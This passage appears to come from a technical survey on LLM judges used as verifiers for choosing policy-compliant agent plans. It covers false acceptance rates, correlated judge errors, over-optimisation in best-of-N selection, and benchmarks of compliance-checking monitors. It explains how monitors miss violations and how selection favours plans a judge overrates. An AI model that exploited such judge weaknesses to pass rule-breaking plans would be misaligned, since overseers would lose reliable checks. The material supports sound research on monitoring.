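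This all-or-nothing answer holds only if every task is equally hard, which is rarely true. One of the models in Iyengar's data solved mathematics problems 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, it would solve 96% of them at least once in ten attempts. It actually solved 61%, because it almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Uneven difficulty makes large pools riskier. Suppose the generator complies 58% of the time on half the tasks and 2% of the time on the other half. The average is still 30%, and with one candidate the results match the first row of the table. With eight, the system submits a compliant plan 52% of the time and a violating one 30% of the time, compared with 78% and 19% when all tasks were equally difficult. On easy tasks the judge soon accepts something, so the extra candidates mostly affect the hard tasks, where nearly every plan is a violation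 and most acceptances are mistakes. If a violation has a utility of −2, the best number of candidates is now two, and drawing eight is worse than never acting.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already found this pattern in programming tasks. They used the tests that came with each task as the verifier, then checked whether accepted programs were correct with a much larger set of hidden tests. They drew 200 programs per task from each model and tried several penalties for submitting a faulty program. At a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models in the comparison.

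Stroebl and colleagues also modeled tasks as either easy or hard, using rates they had measured. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rates imply that an accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy task and 37% of the time on a hard one. If accepting a correct program gains one point and accepting a wrong one loses ten, an attempt gains an average of 0.55 points on an easy task but loses 2.05 on a hard one. Since 42% of the tasks were hard, the average attempt loses about 0.54 points. With this scoring, the best number of samples was zero for almost all the models they tested. Those models are now old, and far fewer of these tasks are hard for newer ones. The result is still a warning for systems that can't tell easy tasks from hard ones, when a mistake is much worse than a refusal. A system that can tell them apart should attempt the easy tasks and abstain on the rest.

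A better generator can also raise the judge's false acceptance rate. Iyengar found that tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. Stronger models write fewer wrong programs, so their accepted programs are still more often correct, but their mistakes are harder to catch. For verifiers that give scores, adjusting the pass mark removed this effect. A false acceptance rate measured with a weaker generator may therefore be too low for a stronger one.

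### Asking the judge again

Judging each plan several times, or with several models, and taking the majority verdict can reduce false acceptances. If the errors were independent, a majority of nine verdicts would raise the ceiling in the example from 80% to above 99%.

Judges tend to repeat their mistakes, however. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the true and false acceptance rates of a majority of $k$ verdicts. The ceiling is then

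$$\frac{pT_k}{pT_k + (1-p)F_k},$$

which depends on the judge only through the ratio $F_k/T_k$. Iyengar showed that $k$ verdicts give a lower ceiling than one verdict exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1},$$

that is, when voting increases false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

For example, suppose that one violating plan in eight has a subtle fault that the judge misses 80% of the time, and that the judge always catches the others. A single verdict then accepts 10% of violating plans, as before. With many verdicts, the majority accepts every plan with the subtle fault, so the rate rises to 12.5%, because voting helps only when most verdicts on a plan are right. If the judge always accepts the same 95% of compliant plans, voting doesn't change that rate, and the ceiling falls from 80% to about 77%.

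Iyengar tested this with eight language model judges. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of all wrong answers. Moving from one verdict to a majority of nine raised false acceptances by 5.2% and true ones by 2.6%. Final success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 percentage points, so the extra verdicts were mainly a waste of money. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, nine verdicts cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised true ones by 7%. Success rose by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidates and 4.8 with 64. Repeated judging therefore has to be tested on each kind of task to see whether it helps.

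Using different models doesn't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 human labels per item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of effectively independent votes:

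$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2,$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, while independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. The best single judge nearly matched the panel, at 71.8%, and on two similar datasets the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. Even unanimous verdicts were wrong 9% of the time. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

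Kohli found the same lack of independence when judges picked the better of two responses, but did not test compliance with written rules. Judges might make less similar errors when the rules are explicit. Still, a unanimous panel is much weaker evidence than it would be if the judges were independent, and a second verifier is more useful if it works differently from the first, such as a coded check alongside a judge.

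### Taking the top score

Many systems submit the candidate with the highest score instead of a random accepted one. Iyengar showed that, as $N$ grows, the success rate of this method approaches the share of good candidates among those at the very top of the score range. The judge's errors on those candidates therefore matter, rather than its average accuracy over all accepted candidates.

Two judges with the same acceptance rates can then give very different results. Suppose each judge marks plans as high, medium or low, and accepts those marked high or medium. Both accept 95% of compliant plans and 10% of violating ones, as before. Judge X marks 60% of compliant plans and 1% of violating ones as high. Judge Y marks 20% of compliant plans and 8% of violating ones as high, perhaps because confident writing raises its marks. The table shows the chance of submitting a compliant plan when 30%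 of plans comply and ties are broken at random.

| Candidates drawn | Random accepted plan, either judge | Top mark, Judge X | Top mark, Judge Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 4 | 66.4% | 71.1% | 61.7% |
| 8 | 77.9% | 88.0% | 64.8% |
| 16 | 80.2% | 95.0% | 57.5% |
| No limit | 80.3% | 96.3% | 51.7% |

With Judge X, picking the candidate with the highest mark is much better than picking at random, but with Judge Y it is worse than random, and the results decline as the pool grows beyond about seven candidates. Picking this way always returns a plan, never an abstention, so every result that isn't compliant is a violation.

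Real scores vary in the same way. In Iyengar's comparison, choosing the answer with the highest combined score from a group of verifiers was right 86% to 93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for choosing among answers that judges accepted. On GPQA, it was right only about 43% of the time, less often than using a single judge's verdict.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, related these differences to a verifier's ROC curve, which plots the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate as the pass mark changes. They proved that the shape of this curve determines accuracy on each task. For the same amount of computation, drawing candidates until one clears a pass mark did better than best-of-N, although both methods approach the same limit. Accuracy with a small pool can't predict accuracy with a large one, which depends on the part of the curve with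 the strictest pass marks. In the table, the two judges are less than ten points apart with four candidates and 45 points apart in the limit. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) combined the curve with the generator's coverage, meaning how well its output covers the good answers, since a strict verifier doesn't help if the generator never produces a good answer.

Filter-then-rank has a related weakness, because the ranking may favour violators that the judge fails to filter out. If the judge missed Plan A's skipped check, for example, the system would choose A over B. The ranking can't affect compliance when the judge makes no mistakes.

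The size of this effect depends on how the ranking treats the violators that the judge accepts. With eight candidates and the rates above, choosing at random among the accepted plans results in a violation 19% of the time. If violators always rank above compliant plans, the rate rises to 44%, and it approaches 100% as the number of candidates grows. If they always rank below, the rate is 4%. Shortcuts that break policy often make a plan quicker and simpler, so violators may well rank higher when the soft criteria reward speed. A designer can test for this by checking whether known violators get higher soft scores than compliant plans.

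### Over-optimising a flawed score

Judge Y's falling success rate is an example of over-optimisation, where selecting harder for a flawed score eventually makes the true result worse. It probably explains why Cobbe and colleagues' results declined with very large pools. Rare errors are enough to cause it. Suppose one plan in a thousand is a violation that the judge mistakenly gives its highest score. The judge will then pick such a plan whenever one appears, and the chance that at least one appears rises from less than 1% with 8 candidates to 63% with 1,000.

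Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, worked out how large the damage can be. They compared the true quality of the best-of-N choice with that of a better way of responding. Once $N$ is large enough, the shortfall is at most, up to a constant factor,

$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}.$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible quality score, $\varepsilon^2$ is the judge's average squared error on the generator's output, and $C$ measures how rarely the generator produces the good responses. As $N$ grows, the first term shrinks because the pool is more likely to contain a good candidate, but the second term grows because the pool is also more likely to contain one that the judge badly overrates. They proved that this growth does occur in the worst case and is not just a weakness of the bound.

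With the best choice of $N$, the guaranteed shortfall shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, whereas with the best possible method it shrinks in proportion to $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the shortfalls are 0.01 and 0.001, ignoring constants. The best $N$ also differs between prompts and is hard to know in advance.

Their remedy is a pessimistic form of selection, which relies less on unusually high scores. It sets a cutoff and chooses at random among the candidates above it, with chances proportional to how far each score exceeds the cutoff. A larger $\beta$ makes the selection more cautious by lowering the cutoff. Suppose four plans score 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. With $\beta = 0.2$ the cutoff is 0.47, and the plans' chances are 54%, 42%, 4% and 0%. With $\beta = 0.05$ the cutoff is 0.75, and the top two plans have chances of 75% and 25%. With $\beta = 0.025$ the top plan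 is always chosen, as in best-of-N. The full algorithm uses one batch of candidates to set the cutoff and a second to make the choice.

For a fixed $\beta$, this method's guarantee does not get worse as the pool grows. On school arithmetic problems, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell with $N$, while the pessimistic method's accuracy levelled off. The user no longer has to guess the right $N$ but has to choose $\beta$, which Huang and colleagues found affects performance.

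Caution can lead to a worse choice when the scores are reliable. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) showed in *Best-of-Tails* that the right amount of caution depends on how extreme the highest scores are. If they are close to the rest, the top candidate is probably good and the system should pick it. A few scores far above the others are more likely to be errors. Their method estimates which situation applies and adjusts its caution to match. It did better than fixed strategies on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences.

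A simpler remedy, known as quantilisation, is to choose at random from a top fraction of the pool. If the system picks from the top tenth, no type of plan can become more than ten times as likely as it was in the generator's output. The one-in-a-thousand violation then has at most a 1% chance of being chosen, however many candidates the system draws. But this protects only against rare errors. In the running example, violations that the judge accepts make up 7% of all plans, so the same rule guarantees only that the chance of choosing one is at most 70%.

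These methods limit the damage from trusting a score too much, but they were designed and tested for response quality, not compliance. None of them replaces a filter for hard rules. They are better suited to ranking plans by soft criteria after the filter has run.

### Checking shared facts

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Evidence*, argued that a system can often learn more by checking facts on which several candidates depend than by judging each plan separately. Their method lists the claims in a pool of candidates and records whether each candidate asserts a claim, denies it or doesn't involve it. The result of one check can then count for some candidates and against others. The system spends a limited budget on the checks most likely to change its choice, relative to their cost.

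In an ideal case, checking individual facts takes far fewer checks than checking whole candidates. Suppose 64 candidates represent every combination of answers to six yes-or-no questions, and exactly one is right. Checking the six facts identifies it, while checking candidates one at a time takes 61 checks to have more than a 95% chance of finding it. In general, the number of fact checks grows with the logarithm of the pool size, not with the pool size itself. Real pools rarely have such a regular structure.

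In practice the gains were small. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on four sets of questions about medical images, with 16 candidate answers per question. Accuracy was only 0.26 to 0.58 percentage points higher than with a simple majority vote, and the method was clearly better than checking claims at random on just one of the four sets. This was probably because the checks were poor. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance at telling right candidates from wrong ones, a model's verdicts on single claims scored between 0.50 and 0.54, while its verdicts on whole answers scored between 0.61 and 0.72.

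The argument may be stronger for policy compliance, because many of the relevant facts are in a database. In the flight example, the booking time and the flown legs affect every plan that cancels. Looking them up once takes less work than asking a judge to assess them in each plan, and it avoids the judge's systematic errors. However, if a record is wrong or outdated, the system would be wrong about all the plans at once. Other violations are in the plan itself, such as Plan D asking for confirmation too late. A lookup can't detect these, so the system still has to read the plan.

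Zhang and colleagues' method for valuing checks would also need to change for hard rules. It gives no value to a check that affects all candidates equally, because such a check can't change which one is best. Suppose every plan in the pool cancels the booking. Checking the booking time wouldn't change their ranking, but if the customer booked 30 hours ago, they all break the 24-hour rule and the system should abstain.

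## How often judges agree with human labels on rule-keeping

The formulas for choosing with an imperfect judge require a measure of how often the judge is wrong. Usually, people decide whether each output in a fixed set meets each criterion, and the judge answers the same questions. Because every judge sees the same outputs, differences in score come from the judges. In the flight example, people would mark Plan A "no" on the check for flown legs, so a judge that answers "yes" has made a false acceptance.

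The simplest score is accuracy, the share of answers that match. It is misleading when most criteria are met. If 83% of them are, a judge that always answers "yes" is 83% accurate and never catches a violation. Balanced accuracy avoids this by giving satisfied and unsatisfied criteria equal weight:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{t + (1-f)}{2}$$

Here $t$ and $f$ are the true and false acceptance rates, measured on single criteria rather than whole plans. A judge that always answers "yes" scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

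### What the human labels are worth

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to agents' long outputs. Its benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 pairs, each with one output and one criterion. In 1,615 pairs the output is a research report, averaging 7,100 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the other 843 it is a coding agent's trajectory, averaging 49,400 tokens.

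Hired annotators and an internal team labelled every pair without seeing each other's answers, and agreed on 90.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.808:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} \approx \frac{0.904 - 0.50}{1 - 0.50} \approx 0.81$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of pairs on which the two groups agreed. The share on which they would have agreed by luck alone is $p_e$, which these figures imply was about 0.50. Peng and colleagues then rechecked the roughly 235 disputed pairs and settled on a final label for each. If both groups had made the same mistake on a pair, the wrong label stayed, and a judge that got the pair right would be marked wrong.

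The hired annotators had a balanced accuracy of 95.4% on research reports and 94.8% on coding trajectories, measured against the final labels. The internal team scored 93.6% and 86.2%. These scores are somewhat inflated, because whenever the two groups agreed, their shared answer became the correct one. Even so, the internal team's coding score shows how hard it is for people to check a rule against a trajectory that can run to 180 turns.

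The criteria were also easier to judge than many real rules, because Peng and colleagues removed any that were subjective, combined several independent conditions or depended on missing information. An organisation's policy may contain many such rules, and the judge still has to assess them.

The annotators marked a criterion as met only if they found positive evidence for it, and they did not count an agent's stated intention to do something as doing it. That makes sense for a finished trajectory, but a candidate plan consists entirely of intentions, so its judge has to decide whether the plan would comply if the agent carried it out. Plans are also much shorter than 49,400 tokens, which should make them easier to judge.

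### How the judges scored

Peng and colleagues tested 18 models as judges in spring 2026. The table shows the balanced accuracy of five of them, with the average of the two human groups for comparison.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding trajectories | Coding: "Rules" | Coding: "Tools" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% | 87.3% | 90.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% | 88.9% | 89.7% |
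| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% | 89.0% | 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4% | 83.0% | 86.0% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% | 70.2% | 64.7% |
| People (average) | 94.5% | 90.5% | | |

Gemini scored highest on research reports and GPT-5.4 on coding, and both were close to the human average. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all released stronger models since, so judges can probably do better now.

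The research criteria mostly cover facts, figures, reasoning and format, so a high score there doesn't show that a judge can detect broken rules. Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, came within two points of GPT-5.4 on research reports but was more than 15 points behind on coding. Anyone choosing a judge for policy compliance should therefore test it on that task.

The "Rules" category, the closest to policy compliance, covers safety rules, system and project rules, and rules about how the agent communicates. It makes up 40% of the coding criteria. The "Tools" category covers whether the agent called its tools properly and acted on the results. A judge may have to find several pieces of evidence scattered across the whole trajectory to assess a criterion in either category.

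Small differences between these category scores mean little, because only 145 of the 843 coding criteria were unmet. If these were spread evenly, "Tools" would contain about 16 of them, and changing the verdict on one would move a judge's score in that category by about three points.

### Where the judges went wrong

Peng and colleagues read through the frontier models' errors and found two main kinds. Sometimes a judge accepted partial evidence as full compliance, and sometimes it added a requirement that the criterion didn't contain.

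One coding rule required the agent to read a file before editing it. When an agent created a file and then edited it without reading it, Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the rule as met because the agent already knew the contents. A judge could make the same mistake with Plan A by deciding that the skipped check doesn't matter because most customers who booked yesterday have not flown yet.

Adding requirements has the opposite effect. On coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 often treated optional or untriggered conditions as compulsory. A judge with this habit might reject Plan C for not asking for confirmation, although C never cancels anything. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive on coding and occasionally overlooked missing steps. On research reports, however, GPT-5.4 became permissive, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. A judge's strictness on one kind of material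 therefore doesn't predict its strictness on another.

These three models mostly made different mistakes, so a second judge from another developer could catch many of the first one's errors. On average, the errors of any two overlapped by 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. The errors were still far from independent, even if these figures sound more encouraging than Kohli's finding that nine judges were worth about two independent votes. If overlap means the share of a pair's combined errors that both judges made, two independent judges that are each wrong 10% of the time would overlap by only about 5%.

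### Prompts, batches and repeated votes

Peng and colleagues also tried several ways of running the judges, using six models and a fifth of the pairs. A strict prompt, which allowed a "yes" only if the output met the criterion explicitly and completely, raised Qwen3.5-27B's coding score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5. It lowered the coding score of Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six on coding, by 9.2. A flexible prompt that accepted equivalent wording lowered five of the six coding scores. They concluded that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, but Kimi's result doesn't fit that conclusion well.

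The sample was also small. A fifth of the coding pairs would contain only about 29 unmet criteria, perhaps four of them in "Tools". Because the overall score weights the four categories equally, changing the verdict on one of those four criteria would shift the score by about three points. The larger effects are probably real, but a difference of two or three points could easily be noise.

Batching, in which the judge answers several criteria in one call, had a much larger effect. On research reports, the changes were mixed and mostly small. On coding trajectories, every model lost accuracy with four or five criteria per call, often by more than ten points, and Kimi lost 20 points with just two. Checking a plan against a whole policy in a single call saves compute, but on long trajectories it may cause the judge to miss violations.

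Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority answer helped a little. Gains were at most 1.2 points on research reports and reached 4.5 points on coding, where most of the improvement came within the first three to five votes. GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes but lost 3.6 with nine. On about a fifth of the coding criteria, this model was wrong more often than right, so extra votes made the majority answer more likely to be wrong. Iyengar found the same effect in mathematics.

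### What a reference answer adds

Some benchmarks give the judge a worked solution to compare with the plan. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 4,209 planning tasks. The judge decides whether a plan is correct, grades it and labels its errors, and one of the six kinds of error is breaking an instruction or constraint. The paper reports 92.22% agreement between the judge and people with the worked solution and 80.83% without it, so disagreement was about two and a half times as common without it.

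A reference plan shows that the task can be done with the available tools, which steps are needed, and what each step depends on, all of which are hard to work out from the task alone. If the judge in the flight example had Plan B as a reference, it would only have to find the step of B that Plan A lacks. Without it, the judge must find the rule in the policy, determine that it applies, and search the plan for a step that satisfies it.

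References can also lead a judge to reject a good plan only because it is different. Sun and colleagues tried to prevent this by telling the judge that the reference was just one valid solution and that a different route was not an error in itself.

A system choosing a plan for a new request has no reference plan, since having a correct plan would make the choice unnecessary. The lower figure is therefore more relevant, but it may understate how well judges check hard rules. This benchmark counts a plan as correct only if it is sound, can be executed and meets all the task's objectives, and much of what a reference shows is whether a plan will work. A judge checking whether a plan follows the rules always has the written policy to compare it with.

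In *AdaPlanBench*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave judges a list of constraints but no reference plan. An agent proposes a plan for a household task, such as removing wrinkles from a suit, without knowing the constraints. Judges check the plan against facts about the home ("there is no iron") and the user's wishes (no tools that produce high heat). If the plan breaks any constraints, the agent learns which ones and tries again. Tasks at the middle difficulty level have about 41 constraints on average.

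The judges reportedly matched the human labels exactly on 89.76% of 166 turns and differed in some way on the other 17. This is good evidence that judges can check explicit constraints, although household preferences are simpler than most company policies.

The rate may still overstate how reliable the accepted plans are. A false alarm leads to another attempt, but a run ends as soon as the judges find no violation, even if they missed one. Repeated attempts therefore raise the risk of accepting a plan that violates policy, as does drawing more candidates.

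### Detecting policy violations directly

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) addresses only whether a trajectory breaks a given rule. Its benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, combines 733 web-agent trajectories with 2,195 rules into 59,997 pairs, of which 42.4% are violations. A typical rule forbids clicking "Delete" without a prior confirmation step. GPT-4o drafted the rules from the trajectories, and people then filtered and refined them.

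A model also wrote most of the labels, after people had labelled some examples for it to imitate. When people relabelled 287 pairs, they agreed with the existing label 89.8% of the time. So a judge that matches 90% of the labels could agree with people anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100% of the time, depending on how often it and people disagree with the same labels.

Wen and colleagues trained a small model, PolicyGuard-4B, on part of this data. Its accuracy on the rest was 90.1%, compared with 90.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger general model, and 89.8% for Claude Sonnet 4. The small model was useful because it took only 22.5 milliseconds per verdict, fast enough to check every action. Much stronger general models have since appeared.

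Models trained to detect unsafe content did badly. Llama Guard 3 was right 42.5% of the time, which is almost exactly the share of violations and so the score a model would get by flagging everything. Llama Guard 2 was right 57.5% of the time, about the score for flagging nothing. These models weren't trained to treat breaking a company's rule about confirmations as unsafe, so a general safety filter can't replace a policy check.

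Missed violations made up 90.3% of PolicyGuard-4B's 1,091 errors on 12,000 test pairs. If the test pairs contained the same share of violations as the whole benchmark, the model accepted about 19% of violations but rejected fewer than 2% of compliant trajectories. Common errors involved missing final confirmations and rules that forbid an action only under certain conditions. In a live simulation, where the model checked each action before the agent took it, it blocked 72% of violating actions, and completion under policy rose from 10.2% to 16.3%.

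Wen and colleagues also tested whether judges can detect a violation early. They cut violating trajectories to their first one to five actions, out of an average of 9.3, and relabelled these prefixes. PolicyGuard-4B was 91.0% accurate after one action but 81.9% after five. They suggest that harmless setup steps obscure the early signs of a violation.

Much of the decline in accuracy may occur because violations are more common in longer prefixes. Llama 3.2 3B missed most violations in full trajectories, yet it was 90.9% accurate after one action and 56.9% after five. A model that nearly always answers "no violation" would produce this pattern if about 10% of the shortest prefixes and more than 40% of the longest contained violations. High accuracy on the first action is therefore weak evidence that a gate can stop violations early.

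### One verdict for each rule

A judge can give one verdict on a whole policy or a separate verdict on each rule. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to judge each rule separately. The model receives a list of rules with each request, predicts how hard each rule is to apply, and writes out its reasoning only for those it rates as hard. It screens what users write rather than agents' plans, but a judge of plans could use the same approach.

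On rules it had not seen in training, the model's F1 score was 88.2 for whole inputs but only 80.1 for individual rules. F1 is high only if the model catches most violations and raises few false alarms. Scoring whole inputs is more lenient because flagging an input that breaks one rule counts as correct even if the model identifies the wrong rule. Flagging the right inputs may be enough for a veto, but it isn't enough for repair, where the generator needs information about what to fix, or for a system that treats hard rules and soft criteria differently.

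When the model reasoned only where it seemed necessary, it achieved the same F1 for whole inputs as when it reasoned about every rule, with about a third fewer tokens. In validation near the end of training, reasoning corrected a wrong verdict in about 23% of the cases where the model used it and made a correct one wrong in about 17%.

The model's F1 for individual rules was 90.0 on easy cases and 63.5 on hard ones. Kazemi Rad and colleagues defined difficulty by how much three other models disagreed about the verdict, and models also wrote the labels. The hard cases therefore probably have the least reliable labels, and wrong labels may cause some of the gap.

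### From accuracy to accepted violations

Even a reliable accuracy score doesn't determine how many violations a judge will accept. For example, GPT-5.4's balanced accuracy of 89.4% on coding is compatible with any false acceptance rate from 0% to 21%. The number of violations accepted also depends on prevalence, the share of candidate plans that violate policy. The table compares three hypothetical judges, each with a balanced accuracy of 89%. The last three columns show the share of each judge's accepted plans that violate policy, at three levels of prevalence.

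| Judge | Compliant plans accepted | Violating plans accepted | Accuracy at 17% prevalence | Violations among accepted plans: 17% prevalence | 50% prevalence | 70% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 83% | 5% | 85% | 1% | 6% | 12% |
| Even | 89% | 11% | 89% | 2% | 11% | 22% |
| Permissive | 97% | 19% | 94% | 4% | 16% | 31% |

At 17% prevalence, about the share of unmet criteria in RuVerBench's coding data, the permissive judge has the highest plain accuracy even though it accepts almost four times as many violations as the strict one. All three judges have the same balanced accuracy. A team can't identify the safest judge from either score, so it needs to measure both acceptance rates. PolicyGuard-4B's estimated rates are close to those of the permissive judge.

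Prevalence varies widely between generators. In Sun and colleagues' benchmark, the judge found constraint violations in 16.4% of the complete plans from GPT-5 and 50.0% of those from the weakest model on this measure. The 70% column matches the earlier example in which 30% of plans comply. An accepted plan is eight to ten times as likely to be a violation at 70% prevalence as at 17%. Subtracting each figure from 100% gives the precision ceiling.

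The strict judge also accepts fewer plans than the permissive one (28% versus 42% of all plans at 70% prevalence), so a system that uses it must draw more candidates or abstain more often.

Most of these studies score one criterion at a time, but a plan must satisfy every rule, so the number of rules also matters. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of satisfied rules and 15% of broken ones, and its errors are independent. With the three hard rules in the flight example, it accepts a compliant plan 86% of the time ($0.95^3$) and Plan A 14% of the time ($0.15 \times 0.95^2$). With 30 rules, it accepts a compliant plan only 21% of the time and a plan that breaks one rule 3% of the time. The ratio between the two rates stays the same, so accepted plans are no less trustworthy, but the judge rejects nearly four out of five compliant plans. A long policy therefore needs a judge that rarely marks a satisfied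 rule as broken, or a first step that reliably removes the rules that don't apply.

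## What changes a judge's verdict

A judge's error rates depend on both the model and how a system uses it. Researchers can show this by keeping an output fixed and changing one thing about the judging, such as the form of the verdict, the other criteria in the prompt or the order of two candidates. Most of these experiments use answers to medical, scientific or general questions and measure quality or human preference. They show how easily verdicts change, but not how often a given setup would miss a broken rule.

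### Scores and explanations

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, had judges check responses to medical and science questions against a rubric written for each question. In their standard setup, the judge considers one criterion per call, writes a short critique and answers yes or no. They changed one feature of this setup at a time, in eight combinations of two judges (the small Qwen2.5-3B and the larger GPT-OSS-20B), two subjects and two generators. Three stronger models supplied the correct labels, so "accuracy" means agreement with those models, not with people.

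When the judges gave scores from 0 to 10 instead of yes or no, GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate in all four settings. The small judge became more accurate in three of its four, but it also gave more credit for criteria that the response didn't meet. Scores changed less than yes-or-no verdicts when the judge repeated the task, partly because the measure counts a one-point difference as 90% agreement. The clearest benefit was fewer ties between responses in all eight settings. These results fit the earlier suggestion to keep scores for soft criteria and yes-or-no answers for hard rules.

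Judges were most accurate in five of the eight settings when they gave the verdict before the critique. But they also accepted more criteria, both met and unmet, than judges that wrote the critique first. For a hard rule, this means a higher false acceptance rate, so giving the verdict first may be less safe even where it is more accurate.

The best order for reasoning and verdict may also depend on the judge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge may write a mistaken critique and then stick to it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested remedies for judge bias and found that reasoning before the verdict was the best single strategy for Claude, GPT-4o and Llama judges on a hard test of choosing between two responses.

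A convincing explanation is weak evidence that a judge's verdict is right. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve judges with human preferences on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. People then read some of the judges' explanations without seeing the responses. When the verdict was wrong, readers could identify it from 87% of the explanations and the correct verdict from only 2%. Someone auditing a judge by reading its explanations would therefore miss most of its mistakes, and needs to look at the plans themselves.

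### One criterion at a time or all at once

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, judging all the criteria in one call lowered accuracy in seven of the eight settings, much as Peng and colleagues had found on coding trajectories. The small judge became more lenient, especially on criteria in roughly the first half of the list, while GPT-OSS-20B changed much less.

One cause is rubric interference, in which a judge's verdict on one criterion changes depending on which other criteria it considers at the same time. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) measured this by changing the list of criteria while keeping the response fixed. The table gives results for medical conversations with up to ten yes-or-no criteria each. The first three columns of figures show the share of verdicts on individual criteria that stayed the same after each change.

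| Judge | Judged together instead of alone | List reordered | Unrelated criteria added | Responses with no verdict changed, together instead of alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73% | 78% | 76% | 8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 82% | 89% | 88% | 22% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 89% | 90% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89% | 90% | 89% | 36% |

Even the largest of these judges changed about one verdict in nine when it saw the whole list, and only 36% of responses kept all their verdicts. The last column matters most for choosing plans, because a single wrong verdict on a hard rule can decide whether a plan runs. Random variation can't explain the changes, because each judge repeated its verdict at least 98% of the time when only the random seed changed. Interference also grew with the length of the list. On research questions with graded criteria, the average change in Qwen3-32B's score for a criterion rose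 from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

As a remedy, the same work proposes training the judge to reason about each criterion in a list much as it would about that criterion alone. On the research questions, this raised the share of responses with no changed verdict from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B. The gains were smaller on the medical conversations, where Qwen3-32B didn't improve. Greater consistency also didn't always mean greater accuracy. When judging medical criteria together, the trained Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1, a stronger model, on 73.1% of verdicts, down from 77.3% before training.

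Separate calls are sometimes less accurate than a combined one. Before training, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1 more often when it judged criteria together than when it judged them alone (77.3% against 72.9%), while Qwen3-32B did slightly better with separate calls. Mikhailov and colleagues found that separate calls made almost no difference when judges gave no explanations. When judges had to explain each verdict, separate calls lowered agreement with people by an average of 3.0 points on a measure that gives equal weight to "first", "second" and "tie".

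Their criteria were broad qualities such as relevance and naturalness, which overlap, so seeing them together may help a judge keep them apart. Hard rules are separate questions with definite answers, such as whether a plan checks for flown legs or asks for confirmation. Peng and colleagues' results on coding trajectories are a closer comparison for these rules, and they favour a separate call for each rule. If separate calls cost too much, a team can at least shuffle the list of rules on a sample of plans and count how many verdicts change.

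### The wording of the criterion

Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how well they could predict a judge's verdicts without seeing the answers being judged. They had Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, judge answers to medical questions against criteria written by clinicians, then trained a classifier to predict Qwen's verdicts from the text of each criterion alone. On criteria held back from training, the classifier's balanced accuracy was 80% to 88%, depending on which model had written the answers.

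This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the answers. Some criteria are hard to meet, and a classifier can learn that answers rarely mention an obscure drug interaction. Bagaria and colleagues therefore ran two further experiments in which difficulty couldn't explain the result.

In the first, another small model wrote two answers for each criterion, one meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. The judge gave both answers the right verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. It got both wrong in 17.8% and gave both the same verdict in the rest. These counts imply that it accepted 59% of the satisfying answers and 40% of the violating ones, for a balanced accuracy of about 60%. The researchers inspected the answers by hand, but some may still not have satisfied or violated the criterion as intended.

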